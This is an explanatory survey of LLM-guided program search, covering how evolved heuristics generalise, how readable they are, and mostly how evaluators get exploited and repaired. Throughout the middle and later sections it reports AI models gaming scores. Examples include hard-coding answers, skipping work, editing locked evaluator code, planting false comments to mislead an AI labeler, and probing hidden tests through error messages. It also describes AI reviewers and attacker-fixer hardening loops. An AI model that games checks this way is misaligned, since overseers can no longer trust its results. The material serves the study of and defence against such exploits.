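Bin packing has a longer record of how evolved programs perform outside their original tests. *Beyond the Hype* compares five evolved rules with five hand-designed ones on 6,064 problems from 12 collections. The hand-designed best-fit rule came first overall. The FunSearch rule that had beaten it on four standard collections held up fairly well, coming second, although it was not the outright winner on any of the 12.

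Another FunSearch rule did far worse. It had evolved on items whose sizes followed a Weibull distribution, a bell-like spread common in scheduling problems. On problems of that type with 5,000 items, it used 0.69% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 4.14% for best fit. Across the 12 collections, it used 113% more than the minimum, compared with about 6% for best fit. A company whose items didn't match the training distribution might therefore have needed about twice as many bins as with best fit.

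The rules transferred better to new problems with familiar item sizes. The researchers created 900 problems with item sizes between 20 and 100, and ordered the items in each so that a particular rule would win. On problems it did not win, the more robust FunSearch rule came within 2% of the winner 77% of the time, compared with 53% for best fit. The FunSearch rule could therefore handle new orders of arrival, even though it lost its advantage when the sizes changed.

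Testing a rule under only slightly different conditions can make it look more robust than it is. *Evolution of Heuristics* (2024) presents a rule from a later search system and tests it with different numbers of items and bin sizes. With 1,000 items and bins of capacity 500, FunSearch's rule did worse than two hand-designed rules, while the new rule used only 2.13% more bins than the minimum. But the item sizes still all came from Weibull distributions. In the broader comparison in *Beyond the Hype*, the new rule ranked eighth out of ten.

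Other problems show similar losses. *RAISE* (2026) reports that when the distribution changed in packing, scheduling and vehicle-routing problems, rules from existing LLM-guided searches got worse, by a factor of 19 in the worst case. Its own search also scores candidates on difficult cases close to the training examples, which kept performance strong across five families of distributions. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) evolves a generator of difficult problems alongside the rules that solve them, and also reports better results on unfamiliar problems. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025) reports worst-case performance about 28 times better than FunSearch's after the language model saw cases where its rules did badly. The developers of the winning method made each of these comparisons, but in all three, a wider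 range of test cases produced rules that transferred better.

*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* explains why the more robust FunSearch rule works where it does. The bins hold 150 units, and items range from 20 to 100. The rule puts an item in a bin if at most 7 units would remain, and otherwise only if more than 21 would remain. Suppose a bin has 60 units free and an item of size 45 arrives. Putting it there would leave 15 units, too few for any later item, so the rule puts the item elsewhere. If many items had a size of 10, one could fit in that space, so there would be less reason to avoid leaving it.

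This strategy needs many items because it keeps space open for later arrivals. With fewer than 90 items, the evolved rule did worse on average than best fit. The researchers made its two thresholds adjustable and tuned them for each distribution, which takes minutes on a laptop. The tuned rules beat every evolved rule the researchers tested, even on the distributions those evolved rules had evolved for. The tuned rules have to be retuned for each new distribution, and they still do badly with few items.

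## Can people or AI reviewers tell why an evolved program scores well?

Researchers could explain FunSearch's more robust packing rule partly because its thresholds were visible in the code. Thompson's tone circuit had no code, and Thompson and Layzell could explain only part of it. LLM-guided search produces programs in ordinary languages such as Python, which a person or another language model can read before anyone relies on them, though a reader may follow every line and still not know why the program scores well.

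### Structure found in short programs

Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable, by which they mean easier to read and understand than a list of numbers. It probably helps that FunSearch favors shorter programs when scores are identical, and that its language model was trained on code that people wrote.

In the program behind the 512-vector cap set, a vector's priority depends partly on whether the same entry appears at matching distances from its two ends. The mathematicians noticed this and simplified the program by hand into an explicit construction. The construction shares some properties with the Hill cap, the largest possible cap set in six dimensions, with 112 vectors.

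Reading another program led to a better result. Mathematicians measure how fast cap sets can grow with the number of dimensions *n* by the capacity, the upper limit of *c*ₙ^(1/*n*), where *c*ₙ is the size of the largest cap set in *n* dimensions. The best lower bounds come from admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found an admissible set of vectors with 12 entries, which raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The program that built this set treated the entries in positions 0, 4 and 8 together, and did the same with three other triples. Researchers then checked the set and found that it stays the same when the entries within any triple rotate.

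They restricted the next searches to sets with this kind of symmetry. There are 3¹² = 531,441 vectors with 12 entries, but the rotations sort them into only 11⁴ = 14,641 groups, and a symmetric set must contain all or none of each group. With fewer choices to make, FunSearch could handle longer vectors. It raised the bound to 2.2195 with 15 entries and to 2.2202 with 24, though the best upper bound was still 2.756. The evaluator had measured only the size of the sets, so the mathematicians would not have learned about the symmetry from the score.

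Experts have also improved evolved programs by editing them. *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) describes using FunSearch to find inputs on which standard algorithms perform badly. On a puzzle called Lovász's gasoline problem, FunSearch raised the record from 2.0 to 3.05, and editing its program raised it to 4.65. For the knapsack problem, experts turned a compact evolved program into a construction with a general bound.

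### From AlphaEvolve's surfaces to Tao's proof

AlphaEvolve's work on Nikodym sets is a more complicated case of people learning from an evolved program. Nikodym sets use the same grid as Kakeya sets, with a prime number *q* of points along each edge. In a Nikodym set, every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Mathematicians look for the smallest such set by trying to delete as many points as possible from the full grid.

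Tao (2025), in *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields*, reports that AlphaEvolve deleted the eight surfaces *z* = *x*^*i* *y* for nonzero *i* from −4 to 4. Each surface has about *q*² points, which suggested that one could delete about 8*q*² points. Deep Think replaced the 4 with an adjustable number and gave an argument, which it labeled as heuristic, that one could delete about 2*q*² log *q* points (using the natural logarithm).

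The mathematicians inspected the argument and saw that they could prove this bound by deleting points at random. Suppose they delete each point with a probability slightly below (2 log *q*)/*q*. The chance that all *q* − 1 other points on a given line survive is then slightly above 1/*q*². About *q*² lines pass through each point, and for large *q* it is almost certain that every point has at least one line whose other points all survive. If we ignore smaller terms, random deletion removes more points than AlphaEvolve's eight surfaces once *q* exceeds about 55.

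A typical surface contains about *q*² points whatever its degree, so the best surfaces to delete are those that lines miss most often. According to the heuristic, a typical line misses a surface of degree 2 half the time, one of degree 3 a third of the time, and one of very high degree about 37% of the time, which favors degree 2. The chance that a line misses *k* such surfaces is 2⁻ᵏ, which stays above 1/*q*² until *k* reaches about 2.89 log *q*. The heuristic therefore predicted that one could delete about 2.89*q*² log *q* points.

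Deep Think found a flaw in this plan. A line through a point on a degree-2 surface usually meets the surface at a second point, so the deleted points would have too few usable lines. Tao avoided this by restoring some random points and repairing the remaining failures separately. This gave a proof for about 2.44*q*² log *q* deletions, while the constant 2.89 remains a conjecture.

Tao writes that the final proofs are entirely human but that output from the AI tools inspired the construction. People got the idea of deleting surfaces from AlphaEvolve's program, worked out why that might help, and replaced the surfaces with better ones, rather than explaining and then using the program itself. In two dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction that Tao could also prove correct, but the mathematician Ferdinand Ihringer recognized it as a special case of a known one.

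### Readable rules that were hard to explain

The Nikodym program came from generalizer mode. Georgiev and colleagues found search-mode programs hard to interpret, but one object those programs produced for the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture inspired another paper by Tao. That is little help to someone who wants to use the program itself, such as a company with items to pack.

FunSearch's packing rules are a good test because they are short and experts have analyzed them. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Julien Herrmann and Guillaume Pallez define "interpretable" more strictly than the FunSearch team does. They ask whether a person could correctly and efficiently predict a method's results, in particular whether someone reading the code could have predicted that it would beat best fit.

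Herrmann and Pallez found the more robust rule fairly easy to explain. It has 11 branches, each giving a priority for a certain amount of leftover space, but removing five of them changes no decisions. They replaced the rule with a smoother version that has only two thresholds. The two versions used the same number of bins on 68.8% of their test problems and differed by fewer than two bins on the rest.

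Those five branches survived because they didn't lower the score. The rule is only 25 lines long, while AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines. Longer files probably contain more leftover branches, and a reader would need to run experiments to identify them.

FunSearch's rule for items with Weibull-distributed sizes is even shorter but much harder to explain. For an item of size *s* and a bin with *b* units free, it calculates

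(*b* − *c*)²/*s* + *b*²/*s*² + *b*²/*s*³,

where *c* is the maximum bin capacity. It then reverses the sign for every bin that the item would not fill exactly. If the rule stopped there, it would choose an exact fit if there was one and otherwise open a new bin. But its last line subtracts from each bin's score the score of the previous bin in the list, so a bin's priority also depends on its neighbor.

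Herrmann and Pallez then stopped relying on the code and compared the rule's decisions, item by item, with those of worst fit, which uses the emptiest bin. When both rules reused an open bin, they usually chose the same one. But when worst fit would have left less than about 20 units free, the evolved rule often opened a new bin instead. The number 20 appears nowhere in the evolved rule's code. Herrmann and Pallez say they would have studied a complete black box in much the same way.

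Their description differs from the rule in ways that are not negligible, but it still seems to capture what makes the rule good, because a simpler rule based on it, with two tuned thresholds, did 0.12% better on the same kind of items. Building a rule from an explanation is a stronger test than judging whether the explanation sounds right. Herrmann and Pallez admit that they may have found the simpler rule more easily because they already knew that best fit could be beaten. The FunSearch team had also correctly described the general strategy of using a nearly full bin only if the fit is very tight.

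People can make an evolved program easier to understand by choosing a simple one that still scores well. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to write programs that model how people and language models play a repeated game. It interprets the simplest programs that fit the data well instead of the ones that fit best. It also treats each program as a hypothesis, because a program can predict a player's moves without working the way the player does. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that explains and compares evolved programs during the search and lets users merge or ban them.

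### AI reviewers

Nobody can read thousands of candidates this closely, so some researchers have another language model review them. They usually ask it only to spot exploits, which is easier than explaining why a program succeeds. A reviewer can reject the schedule that contained only three of 300 transactions just by noticing that 297 are missing. To explain why a complete schedule is fast, it would have to work out which parts of the program matter and when they would stop helping. A program can pass such a review and still fail later. The table-based subroutine that ran at about a third of its original speed in new conditions, for example, had no special case for a reviewer to find.

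*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that reviews programs during the search. A coding agent edits a program, runs it and corrects its own errors before submitting it. After the evaluator scores the program, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. If the second agent flags the program, Vesper excludes it from the parent pool so that later candidates can't build on it.

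Vesper was tested on packing 26 circles in a unit square, with two runs for each version of the system. When GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the programs, the reviewer flagged about 8% of candidates, or about 17% if the agents could also look up earlier attempts in a database. Without a reviewer, some scores exceeded 10¹⁰. These scores are impossible because the circles' total area can't exceed 1, which limits the sum of their radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88.

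The audit of 600 runs found no exploits in circle packing. Vesper's results may differ because its agents work directly on files in a repository that also contains the evaluation code. Even an evaluator that checks the right conditions gives little protection if a candidate can change it.

Ishibashi and colleagues' results give only weak support for their conclusion that the reviewer helped. Once they discarded scores above 3, the best valid result was 2.63599 both with and without the reviewer. Reviewing also used part of the fixed budget, so the search produced 338 candidates instead of 452. A reviewer might be more useful on a task where exploits have believable scores, since a simple score limit would not catch them.

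Ishibashi and colleagues give no figure for how often the reviewer was right. The reviewer flagged nothing when a cheaper model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, wrote the programs. That model was also the reviewer, so it might have missed its own exploits, but it also produced no impossible scores in the runs without review. The researchers infer that more capable models exploit evaluators more, but two models on one task are too few to show a trend.

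Shetty and Jain (2025) added a reviewer to GSO, a benchmark in which AI models try to speed up real software. Their HackDetector gives GPT-5 the tests, the model's change to the code, a human expert's change and a short list of criteria, then takes the majority of several verdicts. On average it classed 30% of a model's attempts as exploits, including 18% that had passed the correctness tests. For OpenAI's o3, exploits that passed the tests made up as much as 30% of attempts. Some of these exploits stored earlier results to avoid recomputing them, and others removed features to appear faster.

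Voting helps only if the errors are at least partly independent. If each of five verdicts had an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But the same model reading the same code is likely to repeat its mistakes. Shetty and Jain tuned the system by checking hundreds of its detections by hand. This can reveal false alarms but not exploits that the system missed, and they report no accuracy figure. HackDetector also has an expert's solution for comparison, which is not available when the goal of a search is to beat every known solution.

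### Held-out tests, AI judges and people

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) measured how well different methods detect exploits. They gave coding agents 154 difficult programming-contest problems. They let the agents read and edit the test files, but hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. People then reviewed the solutions that at least one automatic method had flagged.

Held-out tests only partly separated exploits and shortcuts from honest attempts. Across three agents, 14 solutions passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were exploits, such as programs with the expected answers written into them. Three used a shortcut that works only for some inputs, and the other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other shortcuts, all from Claude Code, passed every visible and held-out test because the tests didn't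 cover the cases where those shortcuts fail.

AI judges did better. GPT-5 read 308 solutions from two of the agents. People had classed 12 of them as exploits. GPT-5 missed two of the 12 and wrongly flagged three of the other 296. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test case. GPT-5 had the problem and the code but not the tests, so a program written to match the incorrect answer may have looked like an honest mistake.

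These figures are encouraging but uncertain. Nine of the 154 problems had faulty or overly strict tests, and most of the exploits came from those nine. On the other 145, GPT-5 missed no exploits, but the two agents had produced only four clear ones. Gabor and colleagues only spot-checked the solutions that no method had flagged, so the count may omit exploits that every method missed. They note that other researchers have had less success with AI judges, especially on larger programs.

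A judge's error rate also matters more in a search. If 8% of 8,000 candidates were exploits and the judge missed one in six, as GPT-5 did, about 107 would enter the parent pool. A search that relies on a judge keeps whatever the judge passes, whereas the agents in EvilGenie were not selected for passing the judge.

### Judges that the search misled

Pourcel and colleagues had this problem with ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles. One language model writes a puzzle for a chosen combination of skills. A second model, the labeler, classifies the puzzle by the skills it requires. ACES then stores the puzzle in an archive that has a place for each combination. The aim is to fill as many places as possible.

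Dharna and colleagues report that when the archive started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments above its code that described a puzzle as requiring skills such as tree traversal, even when the code was simple and did not involve them. The labeler repeated these descriptions. Most of the archive filled up, so the system appeared to be producing a wide variety of difficult puzzles when it was not.

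An ordinary accuracy check might not have revealed this weakness, because a labeler can do reasonably well on typical puzzles and still rely on a false comment. *ACES* (2023) compares the labeler's output with the researchers' own tags on 60 puzzles. About 71% of the labeler's labels were right, and it found 75% of the skills that people had marked. It almost never gave a completely irrelevant label.

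The researchers fixed the problem by showing the labeler only the code, without the comments. Any reviewer that reads evolved programs could have the same weakness. Removing comments is an easy precaution but an incomplete one, because the names of functions and variables can also be misleading.

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) describes an evolutionary search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, so that developers can find its weaknesses. In an early version, a prompt's score was the probability that a safety classifier gave to the model's answer being unsafe. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the search found strange prompts that confused both the model and the classifier. The classifier marked safe answers as unsafe, so the archive filled with prompts that didn't draw unsafe answers from the model.

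Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the classifier's score with a judge that compares answers, then evaluated both versions with the original classifier and GPT-4. The version that optimized the classifier's score had the higher success rate according to the classifier, but the lower one according to GPT-4. It also soon reached the maximum score of 1.0, after which it rarely found an improvement. The comparison judge could still prefer one successful prompt to another, so the search continued to improve them. They found this judge harder to mislead, but it is also a language model, and a longer search might find its weaknesses too.

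## Can an evaluator be repaired faster than search breaks it?

Researchers have repaired most of the faulty evaluators described so far. Oved and colleagues did so by counting the scheduled transactions, and Cheng and colleagues by requiring at least one copy of every expert. Optimists conclude that such faults are ordinary bugs. The code for a check is usually short, and a repair lasts and can be copied by others.

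Search can even help find the bugs. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), the same IBM team points out that one or three runs of transaction scheduling would rarely have exposed the missing check, but 40 runs did. One program left out only about 45 of the 300 transactions and scored 4,973, compared with 4,386 for the best complete schedule. A 13% lead doesn't look suspicious, so someone had to count the scheduled transactions to find the omission.

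Pessimists reply that a search needs to find only one fault in the evaluator, while the people running the search have to find them all. They also expect stronger language models to find faults that weaker ones missed. Their best evidence comes from KernelBench, a collection of 250 tasks in which AI models write fast kernels for graphics processors. Several teams have repaired it since early 2025. Its maintainers write in Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* that after they patch known exploits, "new ones emerge, often even harder to detect". *Kernel Contracts* (2026), which proposes precise specifications for kernels, concedes that these would not eliminate exploits and calls the problem structural.

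The two sides are partly talking about different evaluators. Repairs can be finished when a claim depends on conditions that someone can list, as in circle packing, but there is no obvious end to the checks needed for a claim about speed on a real machine or behavior on every input.

### A scheduler with one check added at a time

Suppose a search evolves a program that schedules 300 database transactions. The program returns a start time for each transaction, and the evaluator scores only throughput, calculated as 300 divided by the time when the last transaction finishes. A sensible schedule that takes 200 seconds scores 1.5, but a program that schedules only three short transactions and finishes in 2 seconds scores 150. Each row of the table adds one check to those in the rows above it.

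| Check added | What an exploit could still do |
|---|---|
| None | Schedule three transactions and ignore the rest |
| The schedule has 300 entries | List one short transaction 300 times |
| Every transaction appears exactly once | Start them all together, even those that change the same record |
| Conflicting transactions never overlap, according to the evaluator's own data | Alter that data, or the score, while the program runs |
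| The program runs in a separate process that returns only the schedule | Contain ready-made schedules for the tested workloads |
| The final test uses new workloads and a time limit | Rely on a quirk of the simulator |
| A real database runs the schedules | Recognize the test workloads by some shared feature and do badly on others |

Someone who needs only one good schedule can stop adding checks once the program runs in a separate process, because by then the evaluator has checked everything that makes a schedule valid. The last two checks are for people who want to keep using the program on new transactions. For example, the simulator that Cheng and colleagues used assumes that every operation takes one unit of time, which is not true of a real database.

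Each check is easy to write once someone has thought of the exploit it prevents. Oved and colleagues recommend recording how much of the task each candidate did (its coverage) during the search, to make later audits easier. They had no such record and had to rely on reruns, but seven winning Cloudcast programs would not run again. Coverage only reveals missing work, though, so it would not catch a schedule that includes all 300 transactions but runs two conflicting ones at once.

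### Keeping programs away from the evaluator

A program that shares memory with its evaluator can pass by using results the evaluator left there. *Kevin* (2025), which trains a language model on KernelBench, describes a fault much like the one behind Sakana's false speedups. A kernel that computed only part of the answer could pass because the reference program had already left the correct output in memory. *Kevin* fixed this by running the tested kernel before the reference program.

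Rerunning a winning program in a clean process also removes leftover data, but it doesn't help when the measurement is faulty. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports an entirely artificial 18-fold speedup that a second run with the same timer would have reproduced, because the generated code did some of its work where the timer didn't measure it.

KernelBench's maintainers suggest comparing a kernel's measured speed with the hardware's maximum. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most about 990 trillion per second at the precision they consider. Any kernel that appears to finish in under 0.138 milliseconds must have benefited from an error or skipped some work. This check catches only impossible speeds, so a slow kernel with a false 20% gain would pass.

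Another repair is to limit which code the search may edit. Because whole-file rewrites had brought more and subtler exploits, Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small edits to marked sections and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more varied designs. Before starting the search, users should remove any code that it has no reason to change. These limits may rule out some good designs that require changes outside the marked sections.

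Edit limits also work only if the software enforces them. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* found that OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers around editable code when the model returned search-and-replace edits. The standard prompt didn't mention the markers either. In one long run, the search changed supposedly locked code and got a falsely high score, so the researchers discarded that program and reported an earlier one. Cheng and colleagues, who also used OpenEvolve, describe code outside the marked sections as immutable under small edits, but the cache study suggests users should verify this.

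Keeping the scoring code where the search cannot change it is safer. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), AI agents improve harnesses, the programs that direct a language model's work. The agents can read scores and even expected answers from the validation tasks, but the scoring code stays in a fixed framework outside their sandbox. *AlgoEvo* (2026) adds counters that track how often a program uses the evaluator. If the counts don't match, or the program bypasses the evaluator, the researchers discard the run.

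Protecting the scoring code doesn't stop a search from fitting its tests. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search for harnesses that write secure code. One variant scored a perfect 100 on the 30 tasks used in the search, up from the original's 46.7, but it was not secure. In other runs, the search repeatedly hard-coded the pattern of crashes in its test tasks into the harness.

### Hidden tests and varied conditions

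Hiding the tests prevents a program from storing their answers, but an evaluator can still reveal information by accident. Peng and colleagues audited 90 runs with hidden test problems. Of 131 failed evaluations, 120 returned an error message containing the location of the evaluator's file, but no program used it. In two runs, the model deliberately made evaluations fail so that the error messages would return values it had computed, though those values contained no hidden data. In three analyses, the agent tried to reconstruct the hidden problems from the scores. It claimed success in one, but only 1.1% of the reconstructed values matched, about what chance would produce.

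This is encouraging, but it depended partly on the models not using information they had received. Peng and colleagues later restricted the error messages. Even without error messages, every score reveals a little about a hidden test, so a long search needs new tests from time to time.

After its false announcement, Sakana AI rebuilt its benchmark around more varied conditions. The company ran a new search on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13x. The average fell to 1.49x when it excluded tasks with weaknesses such as nearly constant outputs or inefficient reference programs. On one excluded task, a kernel appeared to be over 120 times faster because one step always gave 1, and the kernel filled in that value without computing it.

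The new benchmark tests kernels with several input sizes and starting states, and measures time in more than one way. The best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's, far less than the 10 to 100 times that Sakana first announced. The benchmark revealed overfitting but did not prevent it, because the search still optimized speed for a single configuration. On new input sizes, the kernels for two simpler operations lost much of their advantage, while those for a more complex operation kept it.

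*CompoundingKernel* (2026) builds similar tests into the search. It reruns kernels on extreme inputs and on sizes outside the benchmark, including larger ones. Of the new record-holders it checked, 95.9% passed, 1.8% failed, and the rest got neither verdict. These tests check whether a kernel's answers are correct, so the high pass rate is compatible with Gallego's finding that 30% of winning kernels failed to keep their gains under a new setting, mostly because they lost speed.

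Some conditions are impossible to list in advance. When many threads run at once, a program may give a wrong answer only if the threads finish in a particular order. *ParEVO* (2026) runs each candidate five times on networks with about 10 million points to make such faults more likely to appear. A fault that still appeared in only one run out of ten would go undetected in all five runs about 59% of the time.

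### One AI attacks and another repairs

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether AI could find and repair evaluator faults automatically. The researchers first asked three leading models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without doing the work. The models did so on 323 tasks (16%), although they couldn't see the evaluators' code.

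The repair process has three roles. An attacker tries to get a high score without doing the task. If it succeeds, a fixer changes the evaluator to reject that exploit. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the system keeps the repair only if the solver passes. The cycle repeats until the attacker fails three times in a row or reaches a limit.

Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, served as both the attacker and the fixer. It could read the evaluator's code and share repairs across tasks, which an ordinary attacker could not do. The researchers then tested the repaired evaluators against two stronger models that had taken no part in the repairs and could not read the code.

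| Result before and after repair | KernelBench | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76%, then 0% | 39%, then 17% |
| Successful attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 | 61%, then 0% | not tested |
| Successful attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro using published exploits | 62%, then 0% | 50%, then 39% |
| Honest solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted | 98%, then 98% | 76%, then 65% |

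Repair worked better on KernelBench mainly because its tasks share one evaluator. Each task requires a different kernel, but the evaluator always compares the kernel's output with a reference and measures its run time, so a repair for one task can protect the others. For the task the researchers examined, the final evaluator contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from that task.

Terminal Bench tasks have much less in common. Each has its own tests, which run in the same container that the agent has been changing. Some tasks have requirements that no test in that container can check. One requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but from inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. A better evaluator would need access to the underlying disk.

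The fall to 0% on KernelBench is impressive, especially since Claude comes from a different company than the model that made the repairs. But each model had produced 49 kernels without hints, and the researchers scored those same kernels against every version of the evaluator, so the repaired version faced no new attacks. They argue that this makes no difference, because attackers who can't see the evaluator or receive feedback would submit the same programs to any version. That is reasonable for a single blind attempt, but an evolutionary search receives a score after every attempt and can build on whatever works.

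The result also doesn't rule out rare exploits, which a long search would be likely to find. If one attempt in 1,000 could succeed, 98 attempts would all fail about 91% of the time. The researchers counted an attack only if the kernel appeared to be at least 12 times faster than the reference, so a kernel with a false twofold speedup would count as a failed attack even though it could easily win a search.

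Other results from the study suggest that repairs may not keep up with search. The attacker that could read the evaluator's code was still finding new exploits when the KernelBench run ended. In a version where the attacker could not read the code and the fixers shared nothing, the process stopped after two rounds because the attacker found no more exploits. Yet 20% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks and 61% of Claude's worked against that evaluator. An attacker's failure to find an exploit is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

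Repairs can also create new vulnerabilities. On Terminal Bench, one version shared repairs but did not let the attacker read the code. With honest solutions excluded, the success rate of published exploits rose from 43% to 51%. The researchers think the repairs added code that those exploits could use.

### Correct programs that strict evaluators reject

The KernelBench figures in the table come from an evaluator that the researchers made less strict after the repair process. The process had produced an evaluator that rejected every attack and every honest solution from both models. The fixers had blocked the standard method for loading custom kernels, but the only reference program used to check the repairs never used that method, so it still passed.

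The researchers showed the fixer an honest solution that the evaluator had wrongly rejected and asked for the smallest change that would accept it. The fixer relaxed two checks. The final evaluator then accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Claude's, and still rejected all the attacks. The same change to the evaluator from the fifth round let 61% of Gemini's attacks through, because the strict checks had been blocking attacks on flaws that the fixers had not yet repaired.

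Terminal Bench used a language model as its solver, which can reveal such problems earlier because it writes more varied solutions. Even so, the share of honest solutions accepted fell by 11 percentage points. In one debugging task, a new test compared each program's calculations with a reference. It rejected programs that only appeared to finish, but also some that had solved the problem with a different formula.

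An evaluator that occasionally rejects a good candidate does little harm, because the search can produce another. But if it rejects a whole type of solution, the search may never find the unusual program its users hoped for. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for another kind of AI chip, tries to avoid this by writing its rules against exploits into the benchmark and explicitly allowing legitimate low-level code.

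It can also be hard to agree on what counts as an exploit. Sakana's examples of "cheating" kernels include one that multiplies by a diagonal matrix 51 times faster than the original program. A diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, and the kernel gets the right answer while skipping the zeros, which the original did not do. The speedup is weak evidence of skill at writing kernels, but it would be useful to anyone who needed that calculation. *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, a blog post, describes a kernel that passed every correctness test in a public challenge. The AI reviewer called it legitimate, but the system still labeled it an exploit.

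### Random errors and exploitable errors

An imperfect evaluator can still be useful, but some errors do much more damage than others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the programs that score language models during reinforcement learning. It concludes that an evaluator's error rate usually matters less than whether the model can learn to cause the errors.

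Random errors mostly slow learning. If an evaluator accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of correct ones, a simplified analysis predicts that learning slows in proportion to

*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*.

When both shares are 40%, *J* is 0.2, so the model should still learn, but at a fifth of the speed. In one experiment, researchers reversed the scores on 40% of the questions, and a model still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without the reversals. At 50%, *J* is zero and the model learned nothing. The formula is only a rough guide, because another model collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the scores.

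Exploitable errors can be far worse. In another experiment, an evaluator accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to include the word, and its share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar trick worked only half the time, the model did not learn it.

Evolutionary search may be more vulnerable in that last case. Reinforcement learning responds to how well a behavior does on average, but in a search that keeps the best score, an unreliable trick has to work only once. Random error can also keep a program at the top after one lucky measurement. Cheng and colleagues recommend using the median of several measurements, which helps with both problems but not with an exploit that works every time.

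The survey also found that evaluators had rejected many correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and most of these had been rejected because of differences in language, format or notation. A program that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Evaluators based on language models more often make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers.

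The evidence on repairs is mixed. In one study, better protection reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. In another, researchers trained AI judges to reject known tricks, and the average number of wrong answers accepted during training fell from 655 to 42. A fresh search then found new tricks that worked on the repaired judges 9% to 31% of the time. Only seven of the 58 studies tested defenses against exploitable errors while a model was learning, and each covered one task or a few models. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring an evaluator's errors on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, because an evaluator may become less accurate as the model changes.
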